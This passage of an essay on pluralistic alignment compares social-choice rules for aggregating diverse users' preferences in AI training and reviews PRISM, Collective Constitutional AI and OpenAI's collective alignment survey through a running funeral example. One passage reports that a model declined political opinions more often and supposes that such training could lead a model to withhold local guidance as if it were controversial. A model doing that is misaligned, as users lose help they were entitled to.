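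PRISM gives some idea of how much the weighting of users might matter. Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard with a narrower community of users. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than on Chatbot Arena, and some open models did better. The difference could be due both to who voted and to what they asked about, since Chatbot Arena has more coding questions.

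In one experiment, researchers simulated small groups choosing one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew groups from the American sample, found the model each group rated highest, and measured how much other people liked it. Groups of ten chose poorly more often than groups of 100.

They then compared groups of 100 white participants with representative groups of 100. The all-white groups tended to choose models that the American sample as a whole liked better but that left non-white participants worse off. A developer who looked only at the national average would have preferred the all-white groups.

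When Americans saw the best-performing model beside three others, they picked it 45% of the time, so even the most popular model fell short of a majority.

### Community Alignment

Zhang and colleagues recruited 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for Community Alignment, using a data-labeling platform. They paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. The annotators made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. The researchers also built a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity within each country, though they avoid calling it representative. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so other researchers can see how opinion divided, not only the majority label.

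The best evidence on differences between countries comes from the team's separate survey of 15,000 people in five countries. Each country had a wide mix of traditional and secular preferences, and the mix was much the same in all five. Surveys that ask about God, abortion and national pride find clear differences between countries on the traditional-secular scale. The researchers suspect they didn't find these differences because their prompts were everyday ones, such as a request for a funny wedding toast.

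If countries have similar mixes of opinion, changing how much each one counts barely changes the result, and most of the people who lose out will be minorities within their own countries. The mixes may be similar for wedding toasts, but this is less likely for burial, where religion and law give countries different customs.

The survey did find one large difference between countries. Each set of four answers included an ordinary one from Meta's Llama model, which the researchers had not steered toward any value. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The average is 49% if the five countries count equally, about 45% if they are weighted by the square root of population, and about 41% if they are weighted by population, because India has so many people. A developer's impression of how satisfied people are with the usual answer would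 differ noticeably depending on the weights.

Weights also can't help people whose preferred answer is missing from the data. Zhang and colleagues used PRISM's prompts to train models toward four sets of values, including traditional values, with another AI model selecting the answers that fit best. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers beat the untrained ones only about as often as chance, but the success rate rose to around 70% to 90% when deliberately varied answers replaced the originals. PRISM's answers came from 21 models but were too similar to teach the differences between these values.

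### Averaging moral preferences

The Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016, has collected answers from millions of people about whom a self-driving car should hit when its brakes fail. The project's researchers sorted countries by their answers into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. This is another way of drawing boundaries, and it put Japan in the same cluster as Saudi Arabia. The preference for saving the young over the old was weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one, which includes much of Latin America.

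*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) uses 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million of the site's visitors. The method estimates numbers for how much each person cares about features such as the number of pedestrians. It then averages these numbers across people, and the car follows the average. This is weighting by users, because a country's influence depends on how many of its people visited the site.

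In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) calculated how averaging affects a minority. They assume two groups whose members agree among themselves. If each group's list of weights is drawn as an arrow, the angle between the arrows shows how often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree on about half of all choices, and at 150 degrees on about five in six. The share of these disputes that the minority wins is the angle between the average arrow and the majority's arrow, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

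| Minority's share of the population | Disputes it wins at 90 degrees | Disputes it wins at 150 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 2.3% |

The minority always gets less than its share, and even less when the disagreement is deeper, because only the direction of the average arrow affects the car's choices. When the two groups pull in nearly opposite directions, the minority mostly shortens the average arrow and hardly turns it.

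Dishonest answers make things worse for the minority. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always cancel the minority's influence exactly by exaggerating its own views in the opposite direction. If the two sides settle on answers that neither would gain by changing alone, the majority wins every dispute. When the groups are almost equal in size and almost completely opposed, they may never settle.

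Ordinary preference training seems closer to the case where everyone answers honestly, since annotators rarely know how everyone else will answer, although an organized campaign might know. In this two-group model, using the median for each feature removes a group's reason to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute, even when everyone is honest.

A developer who gives a minority weight equal to its share of the population would therefore give it less than that share of the decisions. By the same formula, a group that is 10% of the population would need about 14% of the weight to win 10% of the disputes at 90 degrees, and about 27% at 150 degrees. A developer can't choose the weight from population figures alone, because it also depends on how far apart the groups' values are.

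## Which rules protect small groups, and at what cost?

Instead of giving Community C extra weight, a developer can choose an aggregation rule designed to protect small groups. Researchers have proposed several, and in the burial example most of them yield N, the neutral answer. N doesn't impose A's custom on C, but it still omits what C's families need to know.

The table repeats the share of each community that finds each answer acceptable and adds two columns that some of the rules use.

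| Answer | A (55%) | B (35%) | C (10%) | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M, A's custom | 95% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0.03 |
| N, neutral | 75% | 85% | 50% | 50% | 0.32 |
| L, C's custom | 20% | 60% | 95% | 20% | 0.11 |

### Helping the worst-off group

Maximin chooses the answer whose lowest group score is highest. Here it chooses N, because even the least satisfied community accepts N half the time. Community size makes no difference, so C counts as much as A.

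A model can also vary its answers. If it gave N in 75% of conversations and L in the other 25%, A and C would each find the answer acceptable 61% of the time, and B 79%. No other mix has a higher minimum acceptance rate. Maximin is therefore one of the few rules that can lead a model to give the answer C needs at least some of the time.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the rule to preference training. Their method first has to find the groups. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each reward model on its own annotators and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. After that it trains a single language model, π, to achieve

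max over π of [ min over groups g of R_g(π) ] − β × D(π).

R_g(π) is the average reward that group g's reward model gives to π's answers, and D(π) measures how far π has moved from its starting point. At each step, the method finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the model to raise that group's reward.

In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of simulated people wanted cheerful movie reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary preference training produced cheerful but long reviews. The maximin version produced reviews that were both cheerful and short.

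A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. An ordinary reward model's accuracy on the smaller group's choices fell from 70% when the groups were equal in size to 42%, worse than guessing, when the other group was ten times larger. The next table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers to the starting model's, averaged over three pairs of groups.

| Training | Larger group | Smaller group |
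|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, groups equal in size | 55% | 53% |
| Ordinary, ten to one | 55% | 45% |
| Maximin | 57% | 57% |

The larger group lost nothing. However, each test used only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points may be chance. The researchers also set the number of groups to two in advance, and the method seems to have learned preferences from equal numbers of each, so the first row is the fairer comparison. In the GPT-2 test, one review could satisfy both groups by being cheerful and short. No such solution exists when one group wants a funeral held tomorrow and the other wants it in two weeks.

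In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) reach a similar goal without a reward model. They give each group a weight and multiply it by e^(step size × loss) whenever they train on that group's data, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Groups that the model serves badly gain weight and have more influence on later training.

The method was tested on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with survey questions answered in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The worst-served country did better than under the standard method, and the gap between the best- and worst-served countries narrowed. But the training data recorded each country's most popular answer as the preferred one, so minorities within a country, such as Egyptians who disagreed with most other Egyptians, had no influence.

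Loss is also a doubtful measure of neglect. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, a group that splits evenly on every question has an average loss of at least 0.69 whatever the model does. The method could therefore keep adding weight to a community whose loss is high because its members disagree with each other.

### Multiplying scores

Nash welfare multiplies people's benefits instead of adding them. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but multiplying one person's benefit from each half gives 2 × 2 = 4 for the first answer and 3 × 1 = 3 for the second, so the first scores higher. The same loss reduces the product more when it falls on someone who already benefits little.

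Group-aware consensus applies the same idea to opinion groups. For a statement s,

score(s) = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees) × …

Polis, an online platform where participants write statements and vote on each other's, popularized the score. Anthropic used it to choose principles for a constitution written by the public. If people count as agreeing with an answer when they find it acceptable, N scores 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.50 = 0.32 and wins easily.

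This score blocks imposition well. Nearly everyone in A accepts M, but C's 10% acceptance rate cuts M's score to a tenth of what the other two communities alone would give it. A majority can't offset this by growing, because the formula doesn't include group size.

By the same arithmetic, a score can never be higher than the lowest group's rate, so L can't score above 0.20 while only 20% of A accepts it, even if everyone in B and C does. "The model should be kind to grieving people" might get 95% acceptance from every group and score 0.86. A developer who fills a constitution with the highest-scoring statements will collect many like that one and omit any need that only C has.

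A statement can also fail because voters are indifferent to it. When the score is based on the share of all voters who agree, someone in A who skips a statement about urgent burial lowers its score as much as someone who opposes it.

C's best chance is to find wording that other people can support. Many members of A who reject L as a default might agree that "if a user's faith requires burial within a day, the model should explain how to arrange it". But somebody has to think of that statement and submit it, and A's members have to care enough to vote for it.

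In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) use Nash welfare over individuals to choose among statements by lottery. The resulting lottery is in the core, which means that no group could use its proportional share of the probability to make some members better off and none worse off. If each person valued only one answer, the Nash lottery for the burial question would give M 55% of the time, N 35% and L 10%.

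With the acceptance rates in the table, the lottery would instead always give N. C can't object to that under the core, because its 10% share of the probability would get it L in only one conversation out of ten. C would then get an answer it accepts in 9.5% of conversations, compared with 50% under N. So a lottery can pass this test of fairness and still leave half of C without what it needs.

One method builds a statement word by word. It measures a person's benefit from a statement as the probability that a language model prompted with that person's opinion would write it. In a tiny artificial test with three options at each of four steps, no group could improve on the Nash lottery, but some group could improve on choosing at random and on choosing the text with the highest total benefit.

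Blair and Larson also searched for a single statement that would leave the least satisfied person as satisfied as possible. Their method served that person better than other methods did, including the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for groups. However, they still measured benefit by how likely a person would be to use the statement's words. People often accept a statement they would never have phrased that way, so this measure may undervalue good compromises.

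### Redrawing the groups

Group-aware consensus depends heavily on how people are divided into groups. Suppose the software merges C into B. The merged group is 45% of the population, and its acceptance rate for N is (0.35 × 85% + 0.10 × 50%) / 0.45 = 77%. N's score rises from 0.32 to 0.75 × 0.77 = 0.58 without anyone changing their mind.

Part of the rise in the score comes from multiplying two approval rates instead of three. But the geometric average of the rates, which corrects for this, also rises, from 68% to 76%. B outnumbers C by more than three to one, so B's approval outweighs C's dissent when the two are combined. A developer who required a score of at least 0.5 would adopt N with two groups and reject it with three.

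Maximin has the same weakness. When C was separate, the best mix gave L in a quarter of conversations. With C merged into B, the best mix is about 97% N and 3% M, so C's answer disappears and A's custom returns.

Splitting a group, by contrast, gives it more influence. If C's members were split into three opinion groups, each with C's acceptance rates, N would score 0.75 × 0.85 × 0.50³ = 0.08 and L would score 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.95³ = 0.10. L would win, so C, with a tenth of the population, would set the default for everyone.

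Such a merger can easily happen by accident. Polis forms groups from voting patterns, so if C's members vote like B's on most subjects, they may land in B's group and lose their separate voice on the one subject where they differ. Chakraborty and colleagues' method also infers groups from choices, but someone has to decide how many groups to look for. Using religion or country as the label avoids that problem, but people must disclose theirs, and the label may hide disagreement inside the group.

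If N passes under some groupings and fails under others, the developer should publish that fact with the result.

### Vetoes

Under a veto rule, a community could strike out any answer that most of its members reject. B and C would both veto M, and A would veto L. N would remain only because C is evenly split on it. If a few more members of C rejected it, no answer would be left, and the model would fall back on whatever it had learned from web text.

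The economist Hervé Moulin proposed a milder rule that always leaves at least one option. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) summarizes it as letting x% of the people veto x% of the options. More exactly, a group that makes up a share s of the population can block an option if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − s of the options to that one. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core.

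Suppose the communities rank the answers as before (A: M, N, L; B: N, L, M; C: L, N, M). B's 35% share of three answers is 1.05, just enough to veto one, and B vetoes M. A vetoes L. C's 10% share is 0.3 of an answer, too little to veto any. That leaves N, so C is protected from M, its last choice, but only because B also ranks M last.

With 100 possible answers, C could veto its ten worst. This helps if those ten include every version of M. But if the model has drafted 30 paraphrases of M, at least 20 will remain after C uses all its vetoes.

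Alamdari and colleagues apply the idea to a system's whole policy, meaning how it behaves in every situation. They reject adding up everyone's rewards because people's behavior doesn't reveal how one person's scale compares with another's. Instead, they score a policy for each person by the share of all possible policies that person likes less. The Borda rule adds up those shares. The goal of a newer standard, quantile fairness, is to find one policy that everyone ranks high. It looked especially good when the researchers compared the fairness of the resulting policies.

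Judging whole policies could help C, because a community might accept losing on many small matters if it got its way on burial. But percentiles don't record which matters are small. The calculations also require a complete list of situations and actions, which nobody has for a chatbot. Even with such a list, several of the voting rules are hard to compute.

Vetoes protect only against imposition. C can use one to remove bad advice, but not to add the missing information about whom to call tonight.

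### Choosing by lottery

Some rules choose an answer at random, with probabilities that depend on people's preferences. A maximal lottery picks these probabilities so that no other lottery would win against it on average. For answers y and z, let m(y, z) be the share of people who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A lottery p is maximal if, for every other lottery q,

Σ p(y) × q(z) × m(y, z) ≥ 0,

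where the sum runs over all pairs of answers.

For the three annotators whose preferences form a cycle, the maximal lottery gives each answer a third of the time. But in the burial example, M beats both N and L by 55% to 45%. Any lottery that sometimes gave another answer would lose to one that always gave M, so the maximal lottery always gives M.

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model toward the same target. Halpern and colleagues describe it as a game between two models, each trained to give answers that people prefer to the other's. In practice, a model usually plays against versions of itself. Nash learning does not force all preferences onto one scale of scores, and it keeps distortion as low as possible. But without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it gives C an answer that only 10% of C accepts.

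The model's answer can also switch suddenly. The model would still give M every time if A shrank to 51% of the population, but it would give N every time if A shrank to 49%.

A simpler lottery, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship, picks a person at random and gives that person's favorite answer. On the burial question, it gives M 55% of the time, N 35% and L 10%, so each answer's chance equals the share of people who favor it.

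Developers can't calculate those percentages from ordinary preference data, because populations with different favorites can produce identical results in every pairwise comparison. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proposes an approximation. For each answer i, take its worst result against any rival:

u_i = the smallest share of people who prefer i to some other answer.

The people whose favorite is i all prefer it to every rival, so they can't be more than u_i of the population. The method then gives each answer the probability

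π_i = u_i / (u_1 + u_2 + …).

M's worst result is 55%, N's is 45% (against M), and L's is 10% (against N). These add up to 110%, so the model gives M 50% of the time, N 41% and L 9%. That is close to the true shares, and the method does not require knowing who belonged to which community.

This table shows how often each community would find the model's answer acceptable.

| Rule | Answers given | A | B | C | Overall |
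|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | M always | 95% | 30% | 10% | 64% |
| Nash welfare, group-aware consensus, proportional veto | N always | 75% | 85% | 50% | 76% |
| Maximin with mixing | N 75%, L 25% | 61% | 79% | 61% | 67% |
| Population-proportional | M 50%, N 41%, L 9% | 80% | 55% | 34% | 67% |
| Random person's favorite | M 55%, N 35%, L 10% | 81% | 52% | 33% | 66% |

Both proportional lotteries leave C worse off than N does. They give C's favorite answer about a tenth of the time, but they also give A's favorite, which few members of C can accept, at least half the time. When a decent compromise exists, it serves a small group better than a proportional share of influence. But if C rejected N entirely, C would find the answer acceptable about 15% of the time under the random rule and never if the model always gave N.

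Lotteries are also hard to defend to the person asking. Blair and Larson's guarantee holds before the draw, but a grieving man asking about a funeral sees only the result. His brother may ask the same question that evening and get the opposite advice. Halpern and colleagues say that, over repeated use, sampling from several models preserves the variety in the population, which they think could be especially useful in creative work. That variety helps someone who wants ten ideas for a wedding toast, but not a family that can act on only one answer about a funeral.

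### Lists of statements

Another way to avoid a single winner is to publish a short list of statements that represents the whole population. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) use language models to write such lists in *Generative Social Choice*. Voters normally choose among existing options, but here the models can write new statements and predict how well each one would capture each person's view.

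The method builds a list of k statements to represent n people, one statement at a time. At each step, it looks for a statement that n/k of the people not yet represented would rate highly, adds it to the list, and sets those people aside.

If the queries to the language model work perfectly, the list satisfies balanced justified representation. This means that each statement is matched to an equal share of the people. It also means that if at least n/k people would all rate some possible statement at θ or higher, at least one of them is matched to a statement that they rate at θ or higher.

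The researchers collected 100 Americans' views on abortion policy and produced five statements. They then matched 100 other people to the statements in equal groups and asked how well their statement captured their view. Eighty-four answered "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. That is an impressive result on a divisive subject, although it covers only one topic in one country.

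The guarantee is weaker for a group like C. With five statements, it covers only groups that make up at least 20% of the population, so the list would need ten statements to cover C. Even then, the guarantee is met if just one member of the group is well represented.

*Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), a follow-up to an earlier paper with the same main title, divides up a word limit instead of a number of statements. In its example, nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. Two equally long statements would cover everybody but suggest an even split, so the rule gives the nine people nine-tenths of the words.

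The researchers tested a system built on GPT-4o against simpler methods, including one that gave GPT-4o everyone's comments and asked for a proportional summary. On 41 people's suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky, their system scored 3.54 out of 6 for how well it represented people, compared with 3.06 for the summary. They also checked alternative statements, and found that 5% exposed an underrepresented group with their system, compared with 13% for the summary. On one set of birth control reviews, the figures were 19% and 65%. GPT-4o estimated all these ratings, so nobody in Bowling Green confirmed that the list represented their views.

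Lists handle omission better than consensus scores do, because C's view can appear without A's approval. But they don't prevent imposition, because a list doesn't determine which statement the model follows.

But sharing out words suits a chatbot's answers well, because a default answer can contain more than one piece of advice. C's tenth of a 160-word reply is 16 words, which is enough for "If your faith requires burial within a day, call a funeral director or burial society tonight."

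### What the majority gives up

Protecting small groups doesn't always lower average satisfaction. On the burial question, N has both the highest average and the highest minimum. The maximin mix, however, raises C's acceptance from 50% under N to 61% but lowers the overall rate from 76% to 67%. For each additional member of C who gets an acceptable answer, about nine people in A and B lose one.

Whether that is worth it depends on what each person loses, which acceptance rates don't measure. N might deprive a family in C of a proper burial, while L might pressure a family in A into a hurried funeral.

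*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* compares ordinary preference training with a proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. People preferred the movies chosen by ordinary training to a random one 78% of the time, but some groups' favorites never appeared. They preferred the proportional method's choices only 60% of the time, but even the worst-represented favorite appeared at 49% of its fair rate.

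The trade-off was much smaller when the researchers trained a language model on simulated preferences about writing style. Proportionality rose from 0.38 to 0.50, while the win rate fell from 84.8% to 84.0%. They caution that proportionality is still hard to measure in language models, and this test relied on GPT-4.1 to judge which group each response suited.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves that no rule can both always choose an answer that beats every rival and guarantee each group's favorite a chance in line with its support. Developers can compromise between these goals. The same method has a setting that gradually shifts the probabilities toward the majority's choice, and Ramesh and colleagues describe one that balances the worst-off group against the average. They leave open how to set it, which requires a judgment about fairness as well as tuning.

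### Extreme and dishonest groups

Rules that prioritize the least satisfied group give power to groups that are hard to satisfy. Suppose community D is 1% of the population, and only 2% of its members accept each of the three burial answers. All of D's members accept a fourth answer, X, but only 5% of each other community does. If maximin has to pick one answer, it picks X, because X's lowest acceptance rate in any community is 5% and every other answer's is 2%.

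Multiplying is safer here than taking the minimum, because the product reflects how badly X serves everyone else, while the minimum depends on only one group. N's group-aware consensus score would fall to about 0.006, but X's would be only 0.0001.

C, which is 10% of the population, could also impose its custom on the other 90% by exaggerating its dissatisfaction. Half its members accept N. If C reported that only 10% did, N's lowest rate would fall to 10%, below L's 20%, and maximin would choose L for everyone. Group-aware consensus would choose L too, since N's score would drop to 0.06.

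The population-proportional method limits this kind of power. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* proves that a group with a share w of the population can never raise its favorite's probability above (w + 1)/2 by misreporting. For C that limit is 55%, which isn't reassuring, but there is also a tighter limit that depends on the actual comparisons. In the burial example, C could raise L from 9% to 10% at most. In the movie experiment, a group that misreported gained an average of 6 percentage points under ordinary preference training and less than 0.1 points under one version of the proportional method.

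A developer can also use less formal defenses. It can infer what people want from their choices on many questions, which makes lying harder to plan. It can keep secret how it will use the answers, but this makes the process harder to challenge. Before any vote, it can check X against the floor. It can also ignore groups below a minimum size, but that would exclude a real religious community of 1% as well as a small group of extremists. Both groups could have the same acceptance rates, so the developer would have to find out why D rejects everything else.

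## What did the collective constitution experiments keep, and what did they drop?

In 2023 Anthropic used group-aware consensus to write a constitution for a small version of its model, Claude. About a thousand Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on them, and Anthropic trained the model on the ones that scored best. OpenAI and academic researchers have since tried other ways of turning public opinion into written rules. Each project collected far more opinions than it could use, so somebody had to choose which to keep.

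### A constitution by 1,002 Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography. The company's tools didn't record race, so the researchers couldn't balance the sample by race or check the balance afterward.

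The researchers accepted only people who had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilots without this filter, many submissions were confused or off-topic. The filter probably removed many people who had little contact with the technology. The researchers assumed it would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but passing the filter required much more than having heard of it.

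Participants used Polis, which the researchers seeded with 21 example statements. Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding a new one. In all, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

According to Anthropic's blog post *Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone. It removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate or irrelevant, along with requests that no constitution could fulfill, such as keeping the model up to date with current events. That left 275 statements, about a quarter of the total.

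Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups. The average group-aware consensus score, which multiplies the two groups' agreement rates, was 0.64.

To set the cutoff, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then worked down the ranked list of public statements until they had 95 ideas there too. This put the cutoff at 0.723. They wanted the two documents to be similar because they knew their training method worked with a constitution of that length. If Anthropic's employees had written a longer constitution, more of the public's ideas would have passed.

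The researchers next merged statements that repeated an idea and reworded each one as an instruction, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful." This left 75 principles. Merging slightly helped less common ideas, because an idea that ten people had submitted no longer counted ten times. Anthropic says that keeping the duplicates might have preserved majority opinion better, and that it isn't sure it made the right choice.

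The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. Both were trained with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's usual method. A model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft using one of the constitution's principles, and rewrites it. Later, a grader model compares pairs of answers against a principle, and the model is trained to favor the kind of answer the grader picks.

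The participants never voted on the finished text. The researchers made the final decisions about the cutoff, the mergers and the wording. The public model was an experiment, and the Claude that customers used kept the constitution that Anthropic's employees had put together.

### Which principles survived

The public and company constitutions overlapped by about half. The public's version emphasized objectivity more, and more of its principles encouraged good behavior instead of discouraging bad behavior. It also addressed a minority group's need that Anthropic's employees had left out. Participants had submitted three statements about disability, which became a principle favoring answers that are accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities.

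So a minority's need can pass if nearly everybody else supports it. Disability is more likely to get that support than most minority causes, because it occurs in every religion, region and political party, and most people have a disabled relative or may become disabled themselves.

Other statements failed, including one asking for an AI that puts the common good above individual preferences or rights, and one asking for an AI that puts personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither won enough support in both opinion groups. Dropping both looks evenhanded, and it kept both sides' views out of the constitution.

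But the model still has to answer people who face that conflict. Suppose a man asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near his aging parents. If no principle guides the model, its answer depends on what it learned from web text and other training. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between principles to the model and that such choices need much more human input.

Several statements failed because few people in either group supported them. These included statements that developers should not train AI on principles of diversity, equity and inclusion, that AI should not give advice, that AI should have emotion, and that AI should be an ordained minister.

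The public constitution's most revealing omission is consideration for people outside the West. The researchers' 21 examples included statements about respecting non-Western perspectives, prioritizing marginalized communities, and correcting historical injustices, but none of these has a clear counterpart among the final 75 principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints both constitutions, and the company's version has four principles against harming or offending people from non-Western or less industrialized backgrounds, while the public's has none.

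On paper, the principles written by a small group of employees protected foreigners better than those chosen by a representative sample of Americans. This isn't surprising, since the Americans were choosing rules for a chatbot and no foreigners took part in the vote. But the employees' four principles discouraged offense without requiring useful local knowledge, so a chatbot could follow them all and still not tell a grieving family whom to call.

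### What the cutoff does to a group of 2%

If both opinion groups support a statement equally, about 85% of each (√0.723) must agree. If one group is unanimous, 72% of the other is enough. This is much stricter than majority rule, since it blocks any statement that more than 28% of either group does not support.

However, the rule protects opinion groups, and a religious or ethnic community might not form one. Suppose a community is 2% of the population, and Polis places all its members in an opinion group with half the population. They then make up 4% of that group, so even if they all vote the same way, they can change its agreement rate by at most 4 percentage points.

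The next table shows what happens if 95% of everyone else supports a principle.

| How the community votes | Agreement in its opinion group | Agreement elsewhere | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like everyone else | 95% | 95% | 0.90 |
| All against, inside the larger group | 91% | 95% | 0.87 |
| All against, as a third opinion group | 0% | 95% in both other groups | 0 |

A principle that the whole community rejects passes easily unless the software happens to treat the community as a separate group. The community also can't get its own needs into the constitution. If 70% of people outside the community support a statement about urgent burials, increasing support within the community from 70% to 100% raises the statement's score only from 0.49 to 0.50.

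Even Community C, with 10% of the population, might fail to block a principle. If its members all belonged to a group containing half the population and all voted against the principle, it would still pass with support from 96% of everyone else.

Huang and colleagues report that polarization was low. Their index is 1 minus the gap between the shares who agree and disagree, so it is 1 for an even split and 0 for unanimity. The median statement scored 0.25, which corresponds to a split of about 87 to 13 if nobody passes. But if a 2% community opposed something that everyone else supported, the index would be only 0.04, so a low score is weak evidence that small communities were content with the result.

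Each statement also received few votes. Even if all 38,252 votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have averaged about 139, including roughly three from a community making up 2% of voters.

The researchers could have looked for dissent by comparing demographic groups on the traits they recorded. They chose not to, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming that a few participants spoke for a whole group. These are reasonable concerns when a group has only 20 members. But the researchers also concede that such an analysis could help ensure that marginalized people are represented. Without it, their paper can't show whether any community lost repeatedly.

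### How the public's model behaved

The model trained on the public's constitution was about as capable as the standard model, which was trained on Anthropic's constitution. It scored 72.3% on a broad knowledge test and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the standard model. Human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless the two were.

The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test that gives a model too little information to answer a question and checks whether it falls back on stereotypes. Bias fell especially sharply for disability and physical appearance. The principle about disability may explain part of this, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of a single principle.

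This is good evidence that public input need not make a model more prejudiced. But BBQ measures only stereotyping, and a model can wrong a minority in other ways. For example, a chatbot that doesn't stereotype Muslims may still be unable to give useful information about their funerals.

On a test based on US opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion, probably due to the principles about impartiality. Both models' answers were still closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives.

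Declining to take sides on politics is defensible, and it avoids imposing one group's view on another. But the same training could do harm if it taught the model to treat a request for local guidance as a controversy. The public principle favoring answers that reflect "all sides of a situation" fits N, the neutral burial answer, better than L, which explains how to arrange a burial within a day. Another public principle favors asking for clarification, which would help the grieving man much more than N would. The experiment didn't test which principle would have more influence on the model's answer.

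The public model still took clear positions on some questions. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the evidence shows the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer. The emphasis on objectivity seems to have made the public model firmer about facts and more reserved about politics, which roughly matches its constitution.

Some principles may have had little effect because of the prompts used in training. Constitutional AI trains a model on a set of prompts, and the researchers used the same set for both constitutions. Anthropic says this was probably a mistake, since some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of those prompts. A community could therefore get a principle into the constitution without changing how the model behaves. The researchers also had no direct measure of how well either model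 followed its principles.

### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. OpenAI wanted to know where the public disagreed with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's population. Participants could explain their choices in their own language but had to be able to read English.

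OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their rankings, without being asked to read the Model Spec. Three of the answers reflected different opinions about how to respond, and GPT-4o wrote the other. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

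On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about what a model may say, including political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure is encouraging but hard to interpret. GPT-5 Thinking had already learned from data about human preferences, so it may have ranked answers as people would, even where the Model Spec was vague. The figure is also an average, so a small group may have agreed with the rankings far less often.

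OpenAI looked for improvements in two ways. A researcher read people's responses and drafted changes to the Model Spec. Separately, an AI model examined the disagreements, proposed new wording, and kept proposals that brought the rankings closer to the crowd's. Only the researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method can handle many more responses.

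An automated search for agreement with the crowd will tend to find changes that many people want. OpenAI says it focused on preferences shared across the crowd and left disagreement among participants to future research. It acknowledges that no default will satisfy everyone on some cultural divides, and suggests that later work might define several defaults for people with different values.

The company's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They adopted some proposals, postponed others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or practicality. Participants didn't see the proposed changes, so they couldn't correct misreadings of what they wanted. There are good reasons for some internal control. For example, a participant judging one political message may not consider what happens when somebody orders a million of them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still names collective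 alignment as a way for the public to give feedback, but feedback gives the public much less influence than a vote would.

### From fifteen criteria to four

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed record of what people in the same survey wanted, by publishing the criteria they used to judge answers. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (the model should avoid this) to 10 (the model should do this), and they could also write their own.

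After removing unclear and irrelevant entries, the researchers had 986 prompts with an average of 15.4 criteria each. They released this long version with its contradictions intact. To make a short version, they used language models and human reviewers to merge similar criteria, then kept up to four per prompt that had high average ratings and didn't conflict with one another. About 95% of prompts ended up with four.

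The list was shortened for practical reasons. Some criteria contradict each other, so no answer could satisfy them all, and an answer that tried would often be far too long. The researchers acknowledge that the short version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool."

Small groups were at a disadvantage even before that cut. About 17 people judged each prompt, so a community making up 2% of participants would probably have had no members among them. Unlike on Polis, participants also never saw the criteria that others wrote, so one person's good idea could not win anyone else's support.

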